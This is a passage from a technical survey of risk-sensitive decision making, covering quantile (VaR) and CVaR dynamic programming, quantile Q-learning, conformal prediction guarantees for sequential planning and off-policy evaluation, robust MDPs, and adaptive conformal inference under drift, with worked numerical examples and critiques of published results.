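To divide the budget, Li and colleagues start with a level of zero in every next state. They raise the level of the state with the lowest value until that value increases, then repeat until the budget runs out. One pass through the problem gives the best VaR at every risk level. In the example, the best VaR is 6 for α below 0.04 and 10 for α from 0.04 up to 1. They suggest comparing these values with the quantiles of the policy that maximises the average, to see whether a risk-averse policy is worth using. In the example, the policy that maximises the average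 always gambles. It is also optimal for VaR at α = 0.05, but at α = 0.03 its VaR is 0, compared with the best possible value of 6.

The risk-level table and the target table hold the same information. At the choice, the lowest probability of missing 10 is 0.10, so the best VaR reaches 10 at a risk level of 0.10. In every state and at every step, the best VaR at level α is the largest target that the agent can miss with probability at most α.

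Under both methods, the agent has the indifference that Manski found in quantile maximisers. It has no reason to prefer one action to another once it can no longer reach its target, and no reason to earn more once it is certain to reach it. A second criterion, such as a higher average return, would help in both situations.

Hau and colleagues corrected one detail of this method in 2023. Li and colleagues meant to maximise the lower quantile, but their recursion gives the upper one. At α = 0.04, for example, it gives 10, although the best lower quantile is 6. To get the lower quantile, the agent must use strictly less than the whole budget.

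### Why the same idea fails for CVaR

A similar recursion for CVaR became popular after Chow and colleagues proposed it in 2015. For a fixed policy, the CVaR of the return is

the minimum over weights w(s) of the sum over s of w(s) × CVaR of the return from s at level α × w(s)/p(s),

where p(s) is the probability of state s, the weights add up to 1, and no level exceeds 1. The minimum puts as much weight as it can on the states with bad results. To find the best policy, Chow and colleagues let the agent choose its best action separately for each set of weights, and then took the minimum.

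Hau and colleagues proved that this is wrong, however finely one divides the risk levels. Their counterexample has two starting states with probability 0.5 each, and α = 0.5. One state pays 10. In the other, the agent chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. With the sure 0, the worst half of cases pays 0, so CVaR is 0. With the gamble, the worst half consists of the 20% of all cases that pay −50 and another 30% that pay 10, so CVaR is −14. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0.

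The recursion gives 4. This table shows the weighted sum for three weights on the state where the agent has a choice:

| Weight on the choice | Gamble | Sure 0 | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Each action's CVaR is the lowest number in its column, −14 or 0. The recursion takes the lowest number in the last column instead. That would be correct if the agent could see the weights before choosing and gamble only when they were favourable, but a real agent must choose one action without seeing them.

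The recursion can also select a bad policy. In another example from the same paper, also at α = 0.5, the best action has a CVaR of 50. The recursion gives a value of 100, but the actions it selects have a CVaR of 0. Changing the rewards can make this loss arbitrarily large, and similar examples exist at every α between 0 and 1. The result contradicts several published claims of optimality and affects applications such as motion planning for automated vehicles.

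VaR avoids the problem because its formula has a maximum over levels where the CVaR formula has a minimum over weights. The agent maximises over policies and levels, and the order of two maximisations does not matter. It can also choose the best action in each state separately, since its action in one state does not restrict its action in another. Hau and colleagues extend the proof to any finite number of steps.

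A recursion that Ni and Lai proposed for EVaR in 2022 fails even when the policy is fixed. In one counterexample, the return is 0 or 1 with equal probability and α = 0.75. The recursion gives 1/3, which is the CVaR, but the true EVaR is about 0.14.

A correct method for CVaR adds the accumulated reward to the state, as Bäuerle and Ott did in 2011. Following the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, the agent uses ordinary dynamic programming to minimise the average shortfall for each target, then searches for the best target. Li and colleagues also give a CVaR recursion, but Hau and colleagues note that it uses a different definition of CVaR, which averages the best cases instead of the worst when applied to rewards.

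### How much computation it takes

Xia and Pan cite a 2007 proof by Benati and Rizzi that maximising VaR is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that solves every instance quickly. The difficulty comes from how many different totals the rewards can add up to. If each reward is a whole number from 0 to 100, 50 steps allow only 5,001 totals, but if the reward at step t is either 0 or 2^t, 30 steps allow more than a billion.

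With whole-number rewards of size at most R, Li and colleagues put the cost of their method at the order of

A × S × T × max(RT, S),

for A actions, S states and T steps. This seems too low when a state can lead to many others, because the method may have to read about RT values for each of them, which would multiply the cost by up to S. In either case, the cost grows moderately with the number of states and steps, but in proportion to the size of the rewards.

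For other rewards, Li and colleagues suggest rounding, or storing values at only a fixed number of risk levels, such as 10,000. If the agent rounds each reward down to a multiple of δ, the total over T steps falls by less than Tδ. The VaR computed from the rounded rewards is then still a valid certificate for the true return, and it is less than Tδ below the best possible one. With 50 steps and rewards rounded down to the cent, the loss is less than 50 cents. The hardness result therefore matters mainly to someone who needs the exact optimum.

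The target and risk-level methods fill in equivalent tables, so they should take about the same time. Xia and Pan compared them on random problems with about 10 states, 10 actions and 50 steps, and found similar average times. The running time of their own method varied much less, with a standard deviation of 1.2, averaged over different numbers of steps, compared with 59.7 for the method of Li and colleagues. Xia and Pan conclude that their method is usually more efficient, but the similar average times do not support this.

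For problems without a last step, Li and colleagues multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Each repetition of their recursion then shrinks the error in the values by a factor of γ, as in an ordinary MDP.

### Learning from samples

Both methods need the transition probabilities. Q-learning estimates the value of each action directly from observed transitions. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, adapt it to VaR. The risk-level recursion is unsuitable for this, because the agent needs the transition probabilities to divide its budget. They replace the division of the budget with a random level:

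q(s, a, α) = VaR_α[r + γ × max over a′ of q(S′, a′, U)],

where S′ is the next state and U is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

The earlier example, without discounting, shows why this works. At the choice, the best VaR is 6 at levels below 0.10 and 10 at higher levels, so with a random level U, it is 6 with probability 0.10 and 10 with probability 0.90. From the start, the agent therefore has 10 with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96 and 6 with probability 0.04. The VaR of this distribution is 10 at α = 0.05 and 6 at α = 0.03, as before. The nested objective has a similar formula but would use the fixed level 0.05 at the choice, where the value is 6.

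The random level is used only to compute the values. When the agent acts, it subtracts its latest reward from its target value, then finds the lowest level at which the next state's value is at least the remainder. In the example, the agent still needs 10 when it reaches the choice, so it uses level 0.10 and gambles.

The algorithm learns a quantile from samples using the pinball loss. At α = 0.05, it raises its estimate by 0.05 of a step when a sample lies above the estimate and lowers it by 0.95 of a step when a sample lies below. These movements balance when 5% of the samples are below the estimate. When outcomes are discrete, a range of values can satisfy this condition, and the estimate might drift within that range. Hau and colleagues therefore smooth the loss slightly so that it has a single minimum. They also store values at a limited number of risk levels. Without smoothing, rounding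 the levels down gives a lower bound on the best VaR and a policy that achieves that bound.

The algorithm provably converges if it keeps visiting every combination of state, action, level and time, and if its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. It converges to the solution of the smoothed problem, which may not give exactly the best VaR. In experiments, its estimates approached those from dynamic programming at every amount of smoothing tested, and the resulting policies performed about equally well.

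### What the choice of objective costs in practice

The same paper compares policies on seven small standard problems, with 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.9. The numbers below are the 25% quantiles of the return over 10,000 runs. The fixed-level method learns the distribution of the return but evaluates every state at the same risk level, so it would choose the guaranteed 6 in the earlier example.

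| Problem | Changing risk level | Nested VaR | Fixed risk level | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking beside a cliff | −9.11 | −86.10 | −9.20 | −9.72 |
| Inventory, first version | 237.05 | 202.49 | 234.75 | 234.60 |
| Inventory, second version | 968.31 | 953.00 | 953.00 | 957.45 |
| Machine replacement | −2.84 | −20.00 | −18.21 | −2.95 |
| Population control | −14,348.60 | −14,348.60 | −14,348.60 | −15,077.83 |
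| Swimming up a river | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 32.8 |
| Gambler's ruin | 4.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.14 |

Hau and colleagues write that their method outperforms all the others on every problem, but it ties with several of them on population control and the river. Nested VaR did worse than maximising the average return on five of the seven problems. Nested VaR maximises a different objective, so this is not a failure at its own task, but it is a poor choice for someone who wants a high quantile of the return.

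The policy with the highest average came within about 1% of the best quantile on both inventory problems and within 4% on machine replacement. It did much worse on the river and gambler's ruin problems. Whether a quantile objective is worth the extra computation therefore depends on the problem. One way to find out is the comparison that Li and colleagues suggest, which takes little computation.

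### Larger problems

All these experiments used tables with one entry for each combination, which can't be built when states are images or continuous measurements. Policy-gradient methods avoid tables by adjusting the parameters of a policy directly. Xia and Pan mention two such methods for VaR, from 2016 and 2023, and warn that these methods can get stuck at a policy that is only locally optimal.

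Recent work on quantile objectives includes *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* (2025) and *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (2026). Much other recent work concerns CVaR and related measures. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) uses gradients of quantiles to improve policies for CVaR. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) covers weighted averages of quantiles, such as CVaR. It describes an approach by Bäuerle and Glauner that alternates between finding a function that represents the risk measure and finding the best policy for that function.

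*Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with costs that continue indefinitely. For each candidate value of VaR, it adjusts the cost of every step and solves an ordinary long-run average problem. Xia and Pan take a similar approach to the quantile of a single reward, where fixing a target also turns the problem into one about averages.

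## How can prediction sets bound the result of a whole sequence?

Suppose a doctor makes ten decisions during a treatment, and each prediction set contains its outcome with probability 90%. If the sets miss independently, the probability that all ten contain their outcomes is 0.90¹⁰, or about 35%. If the misses are dependent, this probability can be anywhere from 0%, when each set misses for a different tenth of the patients, to 90%, when all ten miss for the same tenth.

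A guarantee for the whole treatment therefore needs joint coverage, the probability that every set in the sequence contains its outcome.

### Adding up certificates

Let ν_t be the worst utility of the chosen action over the set at step t. If every set contains its outcome, the utility is at least ν_t at every step, so the return is at least the sum of these numbers. Therefore

Pr[return ≥ ν₁ + … + ν_T] ≥ Pr[every set contains its outcome].

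If the prediction sets have joint coverage of 1 − α over all steps, the sum of the step certificates is a certificate for the return. Simeone proved this lemma for one decision, and here the whole sequence replaces the single outcome.

If the doctor knows the sum of the certificates at the start, it is also a lower bound on the VaR of the return. But if she computes each certificate just before its decision, she learns the sum only at the end. To state a bound at the start, she needs a minimum for every later certificate. For example, ordering tests guarantees at least 4 for every X-ray, so ten such decisions guarantee at least 40.

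The sum of the certificates can be far below the VaR. In the earlier example, each of 20 independent steps gives a reward of 1, or 0 if it fails, which happens with probability 4%. At α = 0.05, the VaR of the return is 18. For 95% joint coverage, only one of the 20 sets can leave out failure, because leaving it out of two would reduce joint coverage to 0.96², or 92%. The certificates then add up to 1.

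A set of whole sequences avoids this loss. The sequences with at most two failures have a total probability of 95.6%, and the worst return among them is 18. Separate sets for each step can't express "at most two failures", so they have to include failure at almost every step.

If a policy is fixed in advance, an even simpler method is to run it 19 times and record the returns. By the ranking argument behind conformal prediction, the next return is below the lowest of the 19 with probability at most 1/20, so the lowest return is a 95% certificate. Prediction sets are more useful when a planner wants to compare many plans using the same calibration data, which works as long as the plans don't influence the events the sets describe.

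### Splitting the risk or calibrating whole trajectories

One way to get joint coverage is to split α over the steps. If each of ten sets fails with probability at most 0.01, then by the union bound the probability that any of them fails is at most 0.10, whether or not the failures are independent. Each set then needs at least 99 calibration trajectories, each a record of one whole sequence.

The other way is to give each calibration trajectory a single score, the largest prediction error at any of its steps. The usual conformal threshold for this score is a radius that, with probability at least 1 − α, bounds the errors at all steps of a new trajectory. At α = 0.10, this needs only nine calibration trajectories.

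Even with plenty of data, the two methods can give quite different radii. Suppose that the errors at each of ten steps follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one metre, and that α = 0.10:

| Errors along a trajectory | Radius from splitting α | Radius from the largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent at every step | 2.58 m | 2.56 m |
| The same at every step | 2.58 m | 1.64 m |

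Splitting the allowed failure probability across time steps makes the prediction sets almost no larger than necessary when errors are independent, but much larger when errors persist. Errors in predicting a pedestrian's path usually persist, since someone who turns left unexpectedly will still be off the predicted path a second later.

Using the largest error gives every step the same radius. Predictions usually get worse further ahead, so the late steps determine the radius, which is then much larger than necessary for the early steps. Dividing each error by its typical size at that step, estimated from separate data, mostly fixes this problem.

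### Planning around pedestrians

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues split the risk across time steps in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022), which plans a robot's path among pedestrians. A neural network predicts each pedestrian's position at each future step, and calibration data provide a radius for each prediction. The planner keeps the robot at least a safety distance plus that radius from every predicted position.

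In model predictive control, the robot makes a new plan at every step and carries out only its first move, so the proof needs only the one-step-ahead predictions. All T of these hold with probability at least 1 − α, and when they do, the robot keeps its distance throughout. Because the utility is the smallest clearance along the route, the step guarantees combine through a minimum instead of a sum. The proof assumes that the planner can always find a plan that keeps the required distance, and that the robot doesn't change how the pedestrians move.

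Lindemann and colleagues first tested this in a simulation with three pedestrians, 20 steps, α = 0.05 and 2,000 calibration trajectories. In 498 of 500 test trajectories (99.6%), the pedestrians stayed within all the regions predicted at the start. The excess over the required 95% suggests that the errors cluster in a few trajectories. Replanning at every step reduced the average cost of the route from 414 to 367, because predictions for the near future are more accurate.

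In the second test, a car crossed an intersection among four pedestrians in the driving simulator CARLA. The drive had 60 planning steps, and the calibration set had 1,500 trajectories. Dividing the 5% failure probability by 60 would have made each radius equal to the largest error in the data, so Lindemann and colleagues divided it by 30. By the union bound, this guarantees only 90% coverage over the whole drive. They also used the smallest radius measured for each prediction distance and let the planner relax the distance rule when necessary. The theorem covers neither of these last two changes, but the car broke the rule in only one of 100 runs.

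Others have since built on this approach. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025), for example, presents two more frameworks for planning in dynamic environments.

### When the plan changes the pedestrian

Pedestrians react to cars. If a hospital or a car company calibrates its prediction sets under one policy and then adopts another, it encounters different situations, and the old data are no longer exchangeable with the new. Recalibrating doesn't solve the problem, because it changes the sets' radius, which changes the car's plan and therefore the pedestrians' behaviour again.

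Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, handle this by limiting how much each update can change. They score each trajectory by its largest error and proceed in rounds:

1. Start with a radius r large enough to be safe, and plan with it.
2. Carry out the plan many times and compute the radius q that the observed trajectories require.
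3. Choose a new radius r′ that covers q plus the largest shift in behaviour that the new plan could cause.
4. Plan with r′ and repeat.

The third step needs a constant κ. If changing the radius by one metre can move another agent's path by at most κ metres, then r′ must satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ × |r′ − r|.

When q is smaller than r, the smallest solution is r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ). In one experiment, r was 8 metres, q was about 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6, which gives r′ = (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6, or 3.82 metres. Using 1.31 metres immediately would have ignored how the other agents react to a much bolder plan.

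The guarantee depends on κ, a bound on how strongly pedestrians react. This bound is hard to verify, and it can grow quickly with the length of the plan because each deviation affects the next step. Each round's guarantee also has a 5% chance of failing because of unlucky calibration data. Over 20 rounds, these chances could add up to 100%, so the theory doesn't ensure that every round is safe.

The first experiment had a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, with 50 steps, α = 0.10 and 1,000 runs per round. The predictor deliberately ignored the pedestrian's reaction. With the correction for κ, the radius settled at about 0.78 and coverage stayed at the 90% target. Recalibrating without the correction gave coverage near zero in the early rounds, probably because the car at first kept far away, which made the pedestrian look predictable, and then came closer. Coverage was also near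 zero with a radius of about 0.54, calibrated once on pedestrians who had no car to react to.

These misses needn't mean collisions, since the simulated pedestrian leaves the predicted region by moving away from the car.

In the second experiment, a drone flew among five others. The radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre in five rounds, and the reward rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. No method caused a collision, but the experiment is a poor test of safety because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions. The experiment also used too high a value of κ for the convergence theorem, which requires κ below 1/3.

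Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues computed a 90% radius for each of the five drones and used the largest. This radius covers each drone with probability 90%, but the union bound guarantees only a 50% probability of covering all five together. Scoring each run by the largest error over all the drones, as Lindemann and colleagues do with pedestrians, would give a 90% guarantee for all five together.

### Reweighting old trajectories

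A hospital may want to know what a new treatment policy would achieve before trying it. If it has records from an old policy, it can give more weight to the trajectories that the new policy would make more likely. Zheng and Jin did this for a single decision. Over a sequence, the weight of a trajectory is the product

w = [π(a₁ | s₁)/π₀(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(a_T | s_T)/π₀(a_T | s_T)],

where π₀ is the old policy and π is the new one. The transition probabilities cancel because the patients respond to a given treatment in the same way under both policies. The hospital therefore doesn't have to know them.

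*Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) uses such weights to build an interval for the new policy's return. The method averages the weights of trajectories that have the same starting state and the same return, since only these two enter the prediction. The conformal threshold is the score below which a share 1 − α of the total weight lies, with the new case's weight assigned to an infinite score. The interval contains the new return with probability at least 1 − α if the weights are exact, and this guaranteed probability falls by half the weights' average absolute error if they are estimated.

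The lower end of the interval is a certificate for the return. Foffano and colleagues allow a probability of α/2 for returns on each side of the interval, so the lower end of a 90% interval is a 95% certificate. If a 90% certificate is enough, putting the whole 10% on the lower side gives a higher certified return.

The weights become a problem as the sequence gets longer. Suppose that the old policy chose between two treatments at random, with equal probability, and that the hospital has 1,000 trajectories. The effective sample size, a standard measure of how many equally weighted trajectories would be as informative, is 1,000 divided by the average of w²:

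| New policy's probabilities | 10 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 676 | 208 |
| 80% and 20% | 46 | below 1 |
| Always the same treatment | about 1 | below 1 |

A 95% certificate needs at least 19 equally weighted cases, so only a small change of policy is possible over 40 steps.

Foffano and colleagues tested their method on an inventory problem with 20 or 40 steps and a target of 90% coverage. The old policy chose its order quantity at random 40% of the time and otherwise ordered the best quantity. The new policies worked the same way but chose at random between 15% and 65% of the time. At 20 steps, the conformal methods reached their target. A baseline that estimated the quantiles directly from weighted data lost coverage as the new policy differed more from the old one, and at 40 steps its coverage fell very quickly. With 40 steps and ten possible actions, a single trajectory's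 weight could reach about 170,000 when the new policy chose at random 15% of the time.

### Selecting trajectories instead of weighting them

*Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (Zhang, Shi and Luo, 2022) keeps a sample of the old trajectories that looks as if the new policy had produced it. Drawing an action from the new policy at each step and keeping the records that match would give the wrong mix. Suppose that doctors used to give a drug to 80% of patients, and that the new policy would give it to a random 50%. Matching patients who got the drug would make up 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of all patients, and matching patients who didn't would make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%, so 80% of the matches would have got the drug, rather than the 50% under the new policy.

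Zhang and colleagues instead draw actions in proportion to the ratio of the new probability to the old one. In the example, they would draw the drug with probability 0.2 and no drug with probability 0.8. Of all patients, 16% then match with the drug and 16% match without it, which is the required mix. A final weighting step corrects for any change in the patients' starting states.

The coverage guarantee is exact if the old policy's probabilities are known, and holds only in the limit of large samples if the hospital must estimate them. But the selection keeps 32% of the records at each step, so after ten steps it would keep about one in 90,000. Zhang and colleagues call this the "curse of horizon". They reduce its effect by using weighted versions of all the records and repeating the random selection many times.

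In simulations with 2,000 trajectories and three to five decisions, the intervals generally reached the 90% coverage target. The method was also tested on data from an experiment on two million users of a video app, where the company wanted to know who should see a pop-up recommending the search function. Coverage was between 89.6% and 91.0% for the four versions of the method. This test seems to involve only one decision per user, so it doesn't show how well the method works on long sequences.

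Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, shorten the sequence. They add up the observed rewards for the first k steps and use a learned model to fill in the rest, so the weights multiply over only k steps. This even works for decisions that continue indefinitely, if later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ, their guarantee for very large samples is

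coverage ≥ 1 − α − (half the average error in the weights) − √(2Lγᵏ × model error),

where L is the highest density of the return and the model error is a distance between the estimated and the true distribution of returns. A larger k makes the last term smaller but the weights harder to estimate.

The guarantee can be weak. If γ = 0.8, L = 0.2 and the model error is 0.1, the last term is about 11 percentage points even with perfect weights and k = 5. A nominal 90% interval then has guaranteed coverage of only about 79%.

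The results were better in Gan and colleagues' experiments, which used 200 or 400 trajectories of 30 steps, with k from 1 to 5. Their intervals had coverage close to 90%, while intervals taken directly from the learned model had lower coverage. However, the new policies were similar to the old ones. In one problem, the probabilities of moving between two states changed from 0.4 and 0.8 to 0.5 and 0.7.

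### Conformal Policy Control

These methods evaluate a new policy chosen in advance. A hospital might instead want to know how far it can move towards a new policy while staying safe. If it estimates the risk of many candidates and picks the safe-looking one closest to the new policy, the choice favours candidates whose risk is underestimated by chance.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, calibrate the choice itself. They start with a safe policy π₀ and a new policy π₁ that performs better but may be unsafe, and blend them by limiting how much more likely an action can become:

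π_β(a | x) is proportional to the smaller of π₁(a | x) and β × π₀(a | x).

A low β gives the safe policy and a high β gives the new one. Suppose that every patient has the mostly normal X-ray, so that 10% of them are sick. The safe policy sends a random 10% of patients home and tests the rest, while the new policy sends 80% home. The loss is 1 if the doctor sends a sick patient home, and 0 otherwise:

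| β | Share sent home | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 33% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 50% | 5% |
| 4 | 67% | 6.7% |
| 8 | 80% | 8% |

If the hospital permits an average loss of 5%, the best value of β is 2. To find it from data, the method starts at the safest value and raises β, stopping before the estimated average loss exceeds the limit. It estimates the loss at each value by reweighting the safe policy's records and counting the new patient as a failure with the largest weight any case could have.

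Suppose the hospital has records of 1,000 patients. The safe policy sent 100 of them home, including 10 who were sick. The search stops at a β of about 1.68, and the hospital sends 46% of new patients home. The true average loss is 4.6%, slightly below the limit because the method allows for the new patient.

The search has to start at the safe end because the estimated loss can rise and fall as β changes. If it searched downwards from the new policy, it might stop at a value of β where the estimated loss was low by chance.

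Prinster and colleagues prove that the average loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much β would change, in relative terms, if one calibration case were replaced by another. With α = 0.05, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 6.9%. The theorem requires the safe policy to have an average loss of at most α. It also requires exact weights that account for how earlier data shaped later policies. Computing these is impractical, so the algorithm approximates them.

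The method limits an average loss, and it can also guarantee a VaR. If the loss is 1 when the utility falls below a level chosen in advance and 0 otherwise, an average loss of at most α means the VaR is at least that level.

The guarantee applies to each round of decisions separately. If each round has a failure probability of up to 5%, the probability of at least one failure over ten rounds could be as high as 50%. To control a whole course of treatment, the hospital could treat the entire sequence of actions as one action, but the ratio of the two policies would again be a product over all the steps.

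### Experiments with Conformal Policy Control

In one experiment, Prinster and colleagues tested their method on active learning, where an algorithm chooses which data to collect next. They used three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use, and marked some data points as infeasible. The method kept the rate of infeasible choices at the 20% limit while the prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without a limit, perhaps because the algorithm wasted fewer choices.

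In another experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, a simplified version of protein design. Without control, more than 80% of the proposals soon became infeasible. The method kept this rate near the chosen limit, and limits above 60% gave slightly better sequences than no limit at all. A 60% failure rate is acceptable when a failure wastes only one evaluation, but this result doesn't show that strict limits can be imposed without making the sequences worse.

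Another experiment tested a related method whose control parameter is a confidence threshold instead of a policy. The method was used to filter false statements out of a language model's answers to medical questions. It kept the share of false statements at or below each chosen limit and retained at least as many true statements as the alternatives did.

Prinster and colleagues note that their guarantees hold on average over contexts, and that the method would need to be recalibrated if the kinds of cases that arrive changed.

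### Uncertainty about the model

Instead of predicting outcomes, a decision maker can use the data to estimate the transition probabilities and then plan with them. With little data, many different models are plausible. A Bayesian analysis gives each of them a probability, and the percentile criterion, which Delage and Mannor studied in 2010, chooses a policy by how well it does across these models. For each policy, it takes

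the largest y such that Pr[average return under the model ≥ y] ≥ 1 − α,

where the probability is over the plausible models. As Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out, this is the VaR of the average return.

The criterion protects against errors in the model, but not against poor results that occur by chance even when the model is right. Suppose that in every plausible model a treatment yields 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The average is 9 in all of them, so the criterion gives 9 at any α, even though the VaR of one patient's result at α = 0.05 is 0.

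Maximising the criterion exactly is NP-hard, so researchers usually maximise a lower bound. The max-min rule provides one when applied to models instead of outcomes. If a set of models has a total probability of at least 1 − α, a policy's lowest average return under any model in the set is a lower bound on its value under the criterion. Choosing the policy with the highest such bound is called solving a robust MDP.

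This is easy only for some kinds of sets. The most common are rectangular sets, which let the worst case pick the transition probabilities separately for each state and action. Dynamic programming then works much as usual:

v(s) = max over a of min over p in the set of [reward + γ × average of v(next state) under p].

Rectangular sets give conservative bounds because they allow the worst errors to occur in every state at once. The usual method also divides α by the number of state-action pairs, just as a planner splits the risk over steps, so that the sets contain the true probabilities for every pair at once with probability 1 − α.

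### Why the set of models can be smaller

A confidence region, which should contain the true probabilities, can be very large. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give the standard formula for its size. With S states, A actions and n observations of a state-action pair, the region contains all the probabilities within a distance of

√((2/n) × ln(S × A × 2^S / α))

from the observed frequencies, where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences. With 20 states, 5 actions, 100 observations of each pair and α = 0.05, this is about 0.66. The worst case can therefore move a third of the probability to the worst possible state. To reduce the distance to 0.1, the hospital would need about 4,300 observations of every pair.

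Such regions are larger than necessary because their guarantee covers every policy and every possible set of state values at once. The hospital needs a guarantee only for the policy it will use. Once the state values v are fixed, the transition probabilities p matter only through the average value they imply, which is a single number. A set containing only one model therefore gives a valid bound if that model's average is low enough, even if the set almost certainly excludes the true model, as in the earlier example of the investor with 15 assets.

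The difficulty is that the state values depend on the set, and the best set depends on the state values. Petrik and Russell therefore alternate between the two:

1. Start with a guess at the state values.
2. Build the smallest sets they can find that are safe for all the state values considered so far.
3. Solve the robust MDP with these sets, which gives new state values.
4. Stop if the sets are safe for the new values. Otherwise add these values to the list and return to the second step.

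The bound is valid when the procedure stops, but the choice of sets is heuristic and may not be optimal. A related paper, *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019), shrinks the sets as far as the guarantee allows, but still builds them separately for each state and action.

Lobo and colleagues illustrate how overly conservative the bound can be with one decision at α = 0.2. The three possible next states have rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1, and their estimated probabilities are about 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04. The standard Bayesian credible region includes a model that gives the bad state a probability of 0.18, so its lower bound on the average reward is 0.025. They report a true quantile of 0.17, although an exact calculation gives about 0.15. The bound of 0.025 holds for about 98% of the plausible models, when only 80% was required.

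Part of the waste comes from the two states with a reward of 0.25. The region has to allow for errors in dividing the probability between these states, even though such errors don't affect the reward. With more states, there are more of these errors, so the region has to grow.

Lobo and colleagues avoid building a set. They apply VaR directly in the recursion:

v(s) = max over a of VaR_α[average of (reward + γ × v(next state)) under p],

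where VaR is over the plausible values of p. This is a nested objective like the one that gave misleading values for the return, but here it serves only as a lower bound on the percentile criterion. For the bound to hold in all states together, the hospital must again divide the permitted failures among them. The sets of models that this recursion implies don't grow with the number of states, and in tests on three problems the resulting policies were less cautious than those from credible regions.

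A guarantee for one patient's treatment has to allow for both a wrong model and bad luck. Suppose that for 95% of the plausible models, weighted by their probability, a policy's return has a VaR of at least 40 at α = 0.05. The return then reaches 40 with probability at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. To guarantee 95%, the hospital could require a VaR of at least 40 at α = 0.025 for 97.5% of the models, weighted the same way, since 0.975² is just above 0.95.

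## What can be guaranteed when the data drift?

The conformal guarantees described so far rely on exchangeability, or on corrections for a change of policy. Neither helps when a new virus spreads or a market crashes, because nobody knows in advance how the new cases will differ from the old ones. Without assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee that the next prediction set has a 95% chance of containing the outcome. But a method can control how often its sets miss over a long period by adjusting them in response to past misses.

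### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a method of this kind. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) handles cases one at a time and builds each set with a working risk level α_t in place of α. After seeing the outcome, it updates the level:

α_{t+1} = α_t + η(α − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 if the set missed the outcome and 0 if it contained it, and η is the step size. A miss lowers the working level, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it.

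With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss. Starting from 0.1, three misses in a row bring the level to −0.035. When the level is negative, the set includes every outcome and cannot miss, so the level rises to zero over the next seven cases. If the level exceeds 1, the set is empty and always misses, so the level falls.

The level therefore always stays between −η and 1 + η. Adding up the updates over T cases gives

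number of misses = αT + (α₁ − α_{T+1})/η,

and since the two levels on the right can differ by at most max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + η,

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + η) / (ηT).

With a starting level of 0.1, a step size of 0.05 and 1,000 cases, the bound is 0.95/50 = 0.019, so the sets miss between 81 and 119 times, even if an adversary picks every outcome after seeing the set. Smaller steps weaken the bound. Gibbs and Candès used η = 0.005 in their experiments, which gives a bound of 0.181 after 1,000 cases. At that step size, the bound takes about 9,500 cases to reach 0.019.

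### A long-run frequency of shortfalls

Suppose a doctor applies the max-min rule to each of these sets and reports the resulting certificate. A certificate can fail only when its set does not contain the true outcome, so at most 119 of the first 1,000 certificates fail. This bound holds even if her decisions affect later cases, in the way that a car's movements affect how pedestrians behave.

However, the guarantee gives no probability for the next decision. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream of data. The bound is also uninformative for short sequences. Over a ten-step treatment it is 1.9, which allows any number of failures. A doctor who needs all ten prediction sets to contain the true outcomes therefore still needs joint coverage.

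A predictor can even meet the long-run target without looking at the data. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes one that outputs the set of all outcomes on 90% of days and the empty set on the rest, so its coverage is 90% on any data. A doctor using it would order tests on nine days out of ten, with a certificate of 4. On the tenth day, the empty set would let her promise the maximum of 10 with no evidence, raising her average certificate to 4.6.

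ACI's misses can also cluster. Suppose a market is so calm that the sets contain the outcome for 180 days in a row. The working level then rises from 0.1 to 1.0, and the sets shrink to almost nothing. If a crisis follows, the sets can miss the outcome on 23 consecutive days before the level falls below zero. The miss rate over the 203 days is 11.3%, close to the target, but every miss occurs during the crisis.

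Gibbs and Candès bound the error in the miss probability at a single step, but only under a model in which a hidden state drives the data. Even with no drift and ideal quantiles, their bound on the average squared error is η/2. For η = 0.005, the bound permits a typical error of 5 percentage points, so the miss probability could alternate between 5% and 15%.

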